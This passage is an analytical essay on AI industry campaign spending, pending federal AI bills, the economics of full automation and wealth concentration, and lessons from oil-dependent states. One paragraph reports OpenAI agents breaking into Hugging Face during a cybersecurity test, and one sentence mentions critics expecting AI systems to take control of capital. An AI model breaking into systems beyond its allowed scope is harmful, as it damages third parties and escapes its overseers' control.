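Candidates who spend more usually win, but much of that pattern comes from donors choosing likely winners. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI groups copied, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was a favorite and in 10 of 18 competitive races. Someone who saw only the combined success rate, which is above 90 percent, might credit the money.

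In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House* (1994), Steven Levitt compared House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. The candidates' talents and the district's politics stayed roughly the same, so changes in the vote were more likely to come from changes in spending. An extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, changed the result by at most about a third of a percentage point.

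Experiments on general elections support the same conclusion. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 of them in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Their best estimate was that mail, phone calls and visits had zero effect on people's choice of candidate. Most voters already know which party they prefer. The same methods did persuade people in some primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where party labels help voters less. Television advertising may have a larger effect. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) found in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* that it changes votes, especially in races for lower offices that voters know little about.

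On this evidence, the AI networks were right to spend most of their money in primaries. The weak effects in general elections and the diminishing returns from extra advertisements count against the simplest version of step 3, in which every extra dollar adds the same number of votes.

Legislators have to raise money constantly, pay attention to who gives it, and decide technical questions that few voters follow. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. They randomly chose which offices would be told that the people coming were donors. Members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew. There is less evidence that contributions change votes. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere,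 de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed dozens of studies of congressional votes and found that most detected no clear effect of contributions once they accounted for party and ideology.

Both of those works concern ordinary contributions, which the law caps. A super PAC can also influence lawmakers with money it never spends. Leading the Future's original $100 million would have paid for about twelve campaigns as large as the one against Bores, but any member of Congress could fear being a target. Like structural power, this fear leaves little trace in the records. White thinks that much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage came from such fear, and that the industry's losses in November have reduced that leverage. The same probably applies to AI groups, because a threat works only while lawmakers believe that the money can beat them.

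The industry can also seek favor with the president directly. Tech Oversight notes that technology companies gave seven-figure sums to Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration and became the main funders of his White House ballroom, and that his administration later dropped federal investigations of the industry. This timing does not prove that the administration dropped them in return for the money, since it favored lighter regulation anyway. But seeking the president's favor does not require winning over voters, so the industry's defeats in November are weak evidence about how well it works.

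### Rivals, courts and Congress

Divisions within the industry limit what any one owner can achieve. In the Bores race, Public First more than matched Leading the Future's spending, much as independent oil companies gave Standard Oil's critics money and expertise. However, the two networks disagree about safety rules, not about who should own AI companies or how heavily to tax their founders. Citizens who care about ownership and taxes need other groups to represent them. One possibility is the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists. It spent $612,000 in North Carolina against a Republican whom Leading the Future had helped in the primary, and she lost.

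Competition also keeps profits and power from concentrating in one company. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models were roughly tied on its combined benchmark index. Open-weight models add to the competition because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. A company that raises its prices too far, or tries to decide who may use AI, will lose customers to open-weight models.

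The competitors nevertheless have close financial ties. Google owns more than an eighth of Anthropic. SpaceX sells Anthropic computing capacity under a contract worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That is $15 billion a year, about four-fifths of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Musk therefore profits when a rival of xAI grows. Open-weight models also need chips and data centers, and a few companies own most of those. Price competition among developers could leave their suppliers with much of the gain.

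Governments have started to use powers they already have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California, OpenAI's home state, sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state brought the case even though AI firms and their employees pay it a great deal of tax. The structural power this gives the industry could still affect a settlement.

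Congress has moved more slowly. At the start of December, three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were before Congress and none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of new models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | Distinctive feature |
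|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A bipartisan group with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some unintended harms |

None of the three would do what Leading the Future mainly asked for, which was to override stronger state laws, so its $100 million has not bought the national rules it wanted. But the lack of a federal law also suits companies that prefer light regulation, and new laws are hard to pass in the American system even when most people want them. A failure to legislate could reflect lobbying, gridlock or honest disagreement about what the rules should be, and it is impossible to tell which from the outcome alone.

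Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The new Democratic majorities can reintroduce them, but Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in early 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until the second half of 2028, because the bill delays them for 18 months.

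## What full automation would do to wages and fortunes

Even the leading AI companies still need staff, and American workers receive about half of the country's income. Step 5 of the argument is a forecast that AI will end this dependence on people. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel conclude that if machines could do all work, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when the change came, or to their heirs, unless governments taxed capital heavily worldwide.

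Full automation, in this sense, means that plentiful machines could supply everything human workers make, or a close substitute. People might still work, possibly for high pay.

### Piketty's claim and why most economists rejected it

Thomas Piketty, a French economist, argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until something like a major war interrupts it. The rich save more of their income than the poor. They also earn higher returns, because they can hire better money managers and choose from more kinds of investment. If a family earns 5 percent a year on its fortune and reinvests all the earnings, the fortune more than quadruples in 30 years, while wages that grow 2 percent a year less than double.

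That calculation assumes that the return stays at 5 percent however much capital the rich accumulate. Trammell and Patel explain why it would normally fall. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as capital accumulates, each extra machine earns less, while workers become scarcer relative to machines and their pay rises. Trammell and Patel compare capitalists to owners of oases in a desert. Any one owner gains by digging another well, but if they all dig until the desert becomes a swamp, the price of water falls faster than the supply grows, and together they earn less than before.

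Owners lose in this way when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1, and most evidence suggests it has been. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. For most of modern history, capital's share of income in rich countries stayed between 20 and 40 percent, although their capital stocks grew enormously. Growth in the most advanced economies has also been fairly steady for centuries. If machines could already replace workers easily, they could build more machines without waiting for more workers, so each advance in technology would have permanently raised the growth rate.

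Piketty's main evidence on this point came from Britain and France. In the middle of the twentieth century, both countries had less capital relative to output than before or since, and the capital share was lower too. With an elasticity below 1, the share should have been higher. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those decades. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who found that once he left out housing and corrected for depreciation and changes in prices, the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions.

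### How the elasticity determines the capital share

Economists often describe production with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, in which Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, σ is the elasticity of substitution, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how important capital is in production.

Y = [*a* × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−*a*) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

In a competitive market, capital and labor each earn what one more unit of them would add to output. If *k* is capital per worker, this gives:

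Capital share = *a* × *k*^((σ−1)/σ) ÷ [*a* × *k*^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − *a*]

Suppose the weight on capital is 0.4 and capital per worker rises tenfold, from 1 to 10. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2, the exponent is one-half. Capital's term is then 0.4 times the square root of 10, or 1.26, and labor's is 0.6, so the capital share is 1.26 divided by 1.86, or 68 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the capital share is 0.04 divided by 0.64, or 6 percent. If the elasticity is 1, the share stays at 40 percent.

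| | Before | After, elasticity 0.5 | After, elasticity 1 | After, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per worker | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Output per worker | 1.00 | 1.56 | 2.51 | 3.48 |
| Capital share | 40% | 6% | 40% | 68% |
| Wage | 0.60 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |
| Owners' income per worker | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.36 |
| Return on each unit of capital | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, owners have ten times as many machines but a quarter of their old income, like the oasis owners. With an elasticity of 2, their income rises almost sixfold. Wages rise in every column, even the last, where workers earn 86 percent more but lose a lot of relative power. If capital per worker grew tenfold again, the capital share in that column would reach 87 percent.

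A low elasticity also limits growth. In the 0.5 column, output per worker could never exceed 1.67, however many machines the owners added, because there would not be enough people to use them. The model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) has a similar ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1.

AI could raise the elasticity by supplying the missing workers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls such systems "artificial labour". They do tasks that would otherwise need a person, but people can build, accumulate and own them like any other capital. In Trammell and Patel's example, the third hammer would no longer need another person to use it.

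The capital share can also rise while the elasticity stays low, because the weight on capital goes up when machines take over tasks from people. With an elasticity of 0.5 and capital per worker of 10, raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.9 lifts the capital share from 6 to 47 percent. Workers can therefore take only limited comfort from past estimates of the elasticity, which describe how companies responded when machines could do fewer things.

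### How fortunes could pull apart

A high capital share makes incomes unequal only if capital is unequally owned, as it is in the United States. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everybody held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

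People hold different mixes of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to building robots or running data centers. Company shares are the assets most likely to gain, and their ownership has a Gini coefficient above 0.9. Trammell and Patel guess that the Gini coefficient for income would settle at around 0.95 if everyone then faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and never suffered a large loss.

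They expect inequality to keep rising from there, because some people save a larger share of their income than others. Take two families that each own $1 million and earn 10 percent a year on it. One reinvests 90 percent of its income and the other 20 percent, so their fortunes grow by 9 percent and 2 percent a year. After 50 years the first family has $74 million and the second has $2.7 million. Today the second family's children could still earn good salaries, and the first family's saving would help raise those salaries by giving workers more equipment. Under full automation, neither would do much to close the gap.

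The rich may also keep earning better returns. Young companies produce much of each year's growth, and while they are private, few people besides founders, early employees and large investors can own shares in them. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel think the share will keep rising, because a company's value increasingly lies in technology that small investors cannot assess and the company does not want to reveal. Companies would also have less reason to go public if ordinary people had little money to invest.

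In December 2025, Trammell and Patel pointed out that an American could not buy a direct stake in xAI through a retirement account. That example is now out of date, because small savers can buy shares in xAI's owner, SpaceX, and in Anthropic. But early investors had already made large gains by the time the two companies listed. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could narrow the gap in returns by making companies easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool, but they doubt that the gap would disappear.

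Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up with the wealth. Suppose an investor can repeatedly make a bet with a 60 percent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 percent chance of losing it. Someone who stakes everything each time will soon be ruined. Staking half also loses money in the long run, while staking a fifth makes a fortune grow by about 2 percent per bet. A fifth is the stake given by the Kelly rule, a formula for the fastest long-run growth. If everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything eventually.

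Family fortunes have often ended because an heir spent the money. Under full automation, heirs who did so could not rebuild the fortune by working, and neither could their children. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich families to rely more on trusts that pay descendants an income but stop them from spending the principal. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law requires them to spend 5 percent of their assets a year, which would barely slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

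The same logic applies between countries. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods could make their many workers much more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, this advantage would vanish, and each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Natural resources would help a few countries, but they earn only about 5 percent of income worldwide, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

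All of this assumes that people keep owning the capital, but some critics expect AI systems to take control of it. It also assumes that no disaster, revolution or new technology wipes out the largest fortunes. Such shocks play a large role in Piketty's own theory, and one seems likely over the centuries in which these small differences would compound. Trammell and Patel answer that AI could make both the world and ownership more stable, which is one of the more speculative parts of their case.

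### A global tax on capital

They propose Piketty's remedy, a tax on capital that takes a larger percentage of larger fortunes. They think redistribution would in some ways become easier, as long as democracy survived. Governments would not need to let people keep high incomes as a reward for hard work, and voters tend to regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

The tax would still discourage saving. Lower saving does little lasting harm to the growth rate today, because new technology drives most long-run growth, but in an economy where machines build machines, growth would depend directly on how much owners reinvest. Trammell and Patel would accept slower growth for the sake of equality, and they suggest taxing large inheritances in particular. About half of the money people leave behind is simply what they had not spent when they died, so taxing inheritances should discourage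 saving less than taxing the living.

They also consider several alternatives:

- A tax on land and other natural resources would not drive anything abroad, but it could not raise more than those resources earn, which is about 5 percent of income.
- A minimum spending rule for the rich, like the one for foundations, would stop the keenest savers from outgrowing everyone else.
- Rules that push fast-growing companies to list their shares, or let banks invest small deposits more freely, would give ordinary savers better returns.
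- A flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everybody, would not discourage saving.

Poverty and concentrated power are separate problems. The consumption tax could give everybody a comfortable income and still leave a few people with nearly all the capital, and therefore with most of the means to influence politics. Trammell and Patel favor taxing capital itself because they want ownership to stay widespread.

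A government that raises its tax on capital when others do not will lose investment to other countries. Owners can build their next factory abroad instead of moving an existing one. Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor reinvests all earnings in the low-tax country, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the other after about a decade at a 5 percent return, or within a year at a 100 percent return.

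Full automation would make moving easier for other reasons too. A factory that needs no workers can operate in an empty desert, at sea or eventually in space, and owners whose equipment wears out fast have frequent chances to relocate when they replace it. California's billionaires could threaten to move to Nevada, but most of the companies they owned still needed engineers who lived in California. Owners of fully automated companies would be much freer to leave.

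Countries could agree on a common tax and punish any that refused to join. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks to make Switzerland give up much of its banking secrecy. That worked because Switzerland was small. Today a tax haven's economy stays small because its population does, but a haven full of robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel have only a faint hope that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

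In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that even a perfect worldwide agreement would not be enough, because owners can also escape the tax by saving less. Suppose savers insist on earning 5 percent after tax. If every government takes half of the return, capital has to earn 10 percent before tax. Owners then build fewer machines until machines are scarce enough to earn that much. People work with less equipment, so their wages fall, while owners still get their 5 percent. The capital stock shrinks more when capital can replace labor more easily.

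This is a serious objection for the decades in which most people still live on wages. It weakens as wages become a small part of income, because a tax cannot take much from workers who earn little. The objection also depends on savers refusing to accept less than a fixed return, but in some models of automation, they accept less.

### Could owners receive everything?

Albrecht agrees that AI could raise the capital share but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. Economists normally expect investment to stop when the return on the next machine no longer covers the cost of owning it. That cost is mainly the value the machine loses each year plus the reward savers want for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent. Owners would end up with all income only if the return stayed above this cost forever.

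In the example with an elasticity of 2, the return on capital falls from 0.40 toward 0.16 as capital accumulates, but never below that. If these are annual returns, and machines lose 10 percent of their value a year while savers want 3 percent, then owners need a return of at least 13 percent to keep investing. The return always stays above that level, so they never stop, and the capital share approaches 100 percent. But rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner, and Albrecht considers a loss of 30 percent a year plausible for the most advanced AI hardware. The required return is then 33 percent, and investment stops when capital per worker has only about doubled, with a capital share of 48 percent.

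That example holds the productivity of machines fixed, which is unfair to Trammell and Patel. Old chips lose value because new ones are better, so the progress that raises the hurdle also raises the return on new investment. Buildings and power plants also become obsolete much more slowly than chips. Albrecht does not claim to know which effect would be larger. He argues that Trammell and Patel's conclusion needs several conditions to hold at once, and that an economy could spend a long time with a capital share of 50 to 70 percent.

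Whether capital's share of income reaches 70 or 100 percent may not matter much for democratic control. The richest 1 percent of American households own about a third of the country's wealth. If they also own a third of its capital, a rise in capital's share from 40 to 70 percent would lift their capital income from 13 to 23 percent of all income. They would have far more to spend on politics, although workers would still earn wages and could go on strike.

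*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) reaches a gloomier result about wages without assuming full automation. In its model, households build up wealth but occasionally lose all of it, for instance because a business fails or an heir spends everything. Because of these losses, savers supply more capital only if it pays a higher return. Automation increases companies' demand for capital, so the return rises and stays higher. The gap between that return and the rate at which households discount the future is proportional to capital's share of income.

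A higher return on capital can leave workers worse off even when the economy becomes more productive. In one example, automation raises productivity by 2.5 percent and the cost of using capital by about 10 percent. Capital owners receive roughly a third of income, so their gain alone takes up about 3.5 percent, more than the entire increase in productivity. Average wages fall by about 1 percent in the long run, while output rises by 11 percent.

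Higher returns also make fortunes grow faster. Moll and colleagues calculate that the automation of routine jobs since 1980 could explain about three-quarters of the rise in inequality among the highest American incomes. By their estimate, automation would have raised the top 1 percent's share of the top tenth's income from about 35 to 45 percent. This is probably an upper estimate, because they assume enough automation to account for the whole fall in labor's share of income, and other causes such as weaker unions and superstar firms probably produced some of that fall. They also find that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, as their theory predicts.

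Their model supports Trammell and Patel on returns, but not on inequality spiraling endlessly. Because some fortunes are always disappearing, inequality rises to a new level and stays there. The model also weakens Albrecht's objection to taxing capital, because owners bear part of the tax if savers will accept a lower return when they have to.

Other research is more hopeful about pay, though it doesn't contradict the concern about relative power. *Resolving the Automation Paradox* estimates that labor's share of income in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries is above the level that would maximize wages. This implies that further automation should raise wages even as labor's share falls. The estimate assumes competitive markets, so it may not hold where a few companies dominate. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund study by Rockall, Tavares and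 Pizzinelli (2025), finds that AI could make wages more equal by taking over some highly paid work, but make wealth less equal because well-paid people also own much of the capital.

### Paying for the human touch

Workers could also keep a large share of income if people preferred to buy some things from other people. Fans, for example, pay to watch human chess players although computers have long played better. Trammell's follow-up essay for Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), shows that even a mild preference could be enough.

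In the essay's example, people get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 unit from human services such as live concerts. Satisfaction grows quickly at first and then levels off. Machines multiply, but the amount of human work per person stays at 1. The shares below follow from the essay's formula.

| Machine-made goods per person | Value of one more machine-made good | Value of one more unit of human work | Share of spending that goes to human work |
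|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Once people have more machine-made goods than they can enjoy, one more is worth almost nothing to them, and they spend nearly all their money on things like concerts. Standard economic models tend to miss this possibility because they treat everything people buy as a single product called output.

Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to fall toward zero in the long run. Besides paying for human work, people would compete for other scarce things, such as beautiful beaches, and governments would compete for military strength. A very rich person who wanted to live longer or give to charity might never run out of uses for capital. Human services also take up customers' time, so people might skip an ordinary concert, even a free one, if they could have an evening out that was far better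 in every way apart from being machine-made.

His main reason is that inventors keep finding new things for machines to make. Someone in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend everything else on singers, but people came to want cars and telephones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink has fallen from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth, because competitors kept inventing other drinks. The recent American record also supports him. Richer people spend a larger share of their money on labor-intensive goods, yet the labor share has fallen as the country has become richer.

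The comparison with soda is weaker than the rest of Trammell's argument. People don't drink Coca-Cola because they care about the can, but patients may want a nurse who cares about them, and parents may want a human teacher for their children. Trammell grants that such preferences could last. But today's entertainment industry is discouragingly small. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, and wages in the sector make up less than 0.6 percent. If famous performers took most of the money, the labor share could stay fairly high while ordinary workers received very little of it.

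### How near full automation is

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients have paid people to do, and measures how often the agents' work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3 percent, about twice the score of the next best models in its comparison.

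Such an increase in about a year makes it hard to dismiss full automation as a distant prospect. But the index covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer, so it leaves out nursing, plumbing and childcare. Freelance projects also come with clear instructions and a defined final product, while employees spend much of their time deciding what needs doing.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best average, at 82 percent. But none of the six models Hong tested that month reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had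 trouble identifying the most important findings.

The two sets of results are compatible because a report that meets 82 percent of the requirements may still need an expert to find and fix the remaining faults, and the company keeps paying that expert. As long as the remaining human tasks are essential, cheaper machines can even raise the pay of the people who do them. Workers' share of income might therefore stay steady until machines could do nearly everything and then fall quickly, in which case today's wages would be a poor guide to whether a fall was coming.

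Forecasts of when full automation will arrive vary widely. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Trammell and Patel cite, gave a median date just after 2100 for machines that could do all human work, and a 25 percent chance by 2058. The survey came before most of the progress described here. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also saw about a 20 percent chance that self-improving AI would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

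Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will determine how quickly AI has an effect. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. A hospital that buys a capable system still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. New companies built around AI could avoid some of these delays, and competition would then push older ones to catch up.

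Even after machines could do all work, owners would need years to build enough of them and the power plants and factories to support them. Who gained would depend largely on who owned shares and land by then. Governments that wanted to spread ownership more widely would find it easier to begin while most people could still save from their wages and employers still needed their labor.

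## States that live on oil revenue

Rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources, already need little of their citizens' work. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the term's modern meaning to Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran. A rent is income far above the cost of producing something. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the rent is $60, and a small workforce, often foreign, can earn it. These states come closest to a real test of step 4, the claim that mass democracy has depended partly on the need for people's work.

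### How oil money weakens the demand for a vote

In early modern England and France, kings who wanted more tax had to bargain with the people who paid it, and many historians think representative government grew out of those bargains. A ruler with oil revenue can avoid this bargaining. Suppose two countries each have 5 million adults and a government that spends $10 billion a year. The first government raises all of it in taxes, $2,000 per adult, so it loses $2 billion if a fifth of the taxpayers refuse to pay. The second gets $9 billion from oil and $1 billion from taxes, so the same refusal costs it $200 million, or 2 percent of its budget.

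Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, sorts the case studies of oil states into three explanations:

- The rentier effect is the use of money to keep people quiet. Rulers tax lightly, hand out jobs and favors, and leave little room for independent businesses and associations.
- The repression effect is the use of money to pay for police and soldiers.
- The modernization effect works through society and not through the government. Oil makes a country richer without moving many people into the skilled jobs that give them confidence and bargaining power.

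The third explanation is closest to the worry about AI because it concerns what people do all day, not just how the government gets its money.

John Waterbury, a specialist whom Ross cites, does not accept the argument about taxes. He found that heavy taxation in the Middle East led to revolts but hardly ever to demands for democracy.

### What comparisons between countries show

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for how democratic it was. After he accounted for income, religion, past government and OECD membership, greater reliance on oil exports predicted less democracy five years later. Reliance as high as Nigeria's or Kuwait's predicted a score about 1.5 points lower. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops, which employ many more people, did not.

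The damage was much smaller in richer countries. For a country of 20 million people that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year, the model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if income per person was $800 beforehand, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Ross found some support for all three explanations, though the ones he could measure accounted for little of oil's estimated effect. Adding taxes to the model shrank that estimate by 17 percent, and adding military spending shrank it by 6 percent. A more serious weakness, which appears in a footnote, is that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when Ross used a method that compares each country only with itself over time.

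*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) compares the same countries before and after they became rich from oil. A country may have both oil and a dictator for some older reason, such as its colonial history, and this comparison rules out reasons that don't change over time. The study covers 53 countries that relied on natural resources, using records that go back as far as 1800. Democracy tended to decline as resource income grew in only eight of them. In 19 the two rose together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern.

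Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and agreed there was no strong evidence of an oil curse before the 1970s. But until 1918 no country produced even $100 of oil per person a year, and for decades afterward a few large foreign companies kept most of the profits. Then governments nationalized the industry. One estimate that Andersen and Ross cite puts governments' share of oil profits at 50 percent in the early 1960s and 98 percent by 1974. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. With a higher cutoff of $500 of oil per person, they did so at five times the rate.

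They also objected that Haber and Menaldo's country histories had no control group. A drug is probably harmful if patients who take it recover slightly while similar patients who don't take it recover fully. Similarly, many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries democratized further and faster.

I find this reply mostly convincing on timing.

The size of the effect is much less certain. A large rise in oil income lowered a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the break came in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross also say they cannot prove that nationalization was the cause.

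Later reviews disagree about how far the finding extends. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a statistical summary of 29 studies that found a harmful effect overall, and notes that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Smith and Waldner think any curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers became democratic, and Venezuela was a democracy for decades while living on oil. They also see survivorship bias in the Gulf, where oil and British protection helped very small monarchies stay independent. Larger countries absorbed most similar monarchies that lacked oil, so researchers have nothing to compare the survivors with.

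Most of this research is about whether dictatorships become democratic. Whether existing democracies survive matters more for AI, because the leading American AI companies operate in one. *The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) covers both questions, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Dependence on resources made dictatorships less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Other studies of existing democracies have mixed results, and some find that oil makes democracies more stable.

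### Norway and Kuwait

Norway had been a stable, independent democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a free press, when drillers found its first big oil field in 1969. Voters could therefore decide what to do with the money. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, but it still depends on its citizens, who pay high taxes on their wages and mostly work in other industries.

Before oil, Kuwait's ruling family relied on money from pearl merchants, who could take their boats to another port if the family asked for too much. In 1938 leading merchants set up an assembly that claimed control over the budget, and the emir dissolved it within months. Oil exports began in 1946. Jill Crystal, whose research Ross cites, found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. Kuwaitis today pay no income tax, and most who have jobs work for the state.

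States that live on oil revenue can still have some political representation. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for most of the time since 1963, and its members often challenged ministers. But in May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years, and he could do so without risking his revenue.

Norway and Kuwait differ in too many other ways for this contrast to prove that the order of events decided the outcome, but it is consistent with what Wiens and colleagues found across many more countries.

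People without a vote can still live well. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea in *From Rents to Welfare* (2023). Each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to rulers' fear of rebellion. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion and had to win people over, whereas Equatorial Guinea's president faced no comparable threat.

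### Why elites extended the vote

Fear of revolt is also central to the best-known economic theory of democracy, which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson set out in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their model, a rich elite governs, and the poor majority can occasionally threaten a revolution, for instance during a recession or after a lost war. The elite can repress the revolt, promise to share its wealth, or give the majority the vote. But the poor know in advance that the elite will have no reason to keep sharing its wealth once the threat has passed.

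An example shows when promises fail. Suppose a revolution would be worth $50 a year to each worker, after subtracting the damage it does. The elite will pay each worker $100 in years when there is a threat of revolt and nothing in other years.

| How often revolt threatens | Average yearly value of the elite's promises | What workers do without the vote |
|---|---|---|
| One year in four | $25 | Revolt |
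| Three years in four | $75 | Accept the money |

In the first row, the elite can prevent a revolution by extending the vote, because workers keep the vote after the crisis ends. If voters would then tax the rich enough to give each worker $60 every year, workers prefer that to revolting, and the elite keeps most of its wealth. In the second row, the elite never has to share power, because workers are strong enough to collect payments nearly every year. Acemoglu and Robinson offer this as a reason Germany, which had an unusually strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became fully democratic.

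Some evidence supports the theory that governments extend the vote when they fear revolution. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014) that European governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions broke out in other countries. The theory fits other cases poorly. Most governments that gave women the vote did not fear an uprising by women, and parties have sometimes extended the vote because they expected the new voters to support them.

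The theory depends on people's ability to revolt, which is different from employers' need for their labor. But the two are connected, because factories brought together large numbers of people who could organize and strike, and armies recruited soldiers from the same families.

### From oil to AI

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, applies this reasoning to automation. Democracy has been common only in recent centuries, and if industrialization helped it spread, automation could reverse that spread. As labor lost value, people would have more reason to demand radical redistribution, and elites would have less reason to accept democracy. Garfinkel thinks dictatorship will more likely than not become the usual form of government again. That forecast relies on a disputed account of why democracy spread, and habits and laws can outlive the conditions that produced them.

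*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) starts from the rentier state. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power. A government that lived on AI revenue would lose the first reason. It would gain little from schools that prepare children for jobs that no longer exist. Parents' lasting wish for human teachers, a common reply to this argument, wouldn't help much if nobody had a reason to fund the school.

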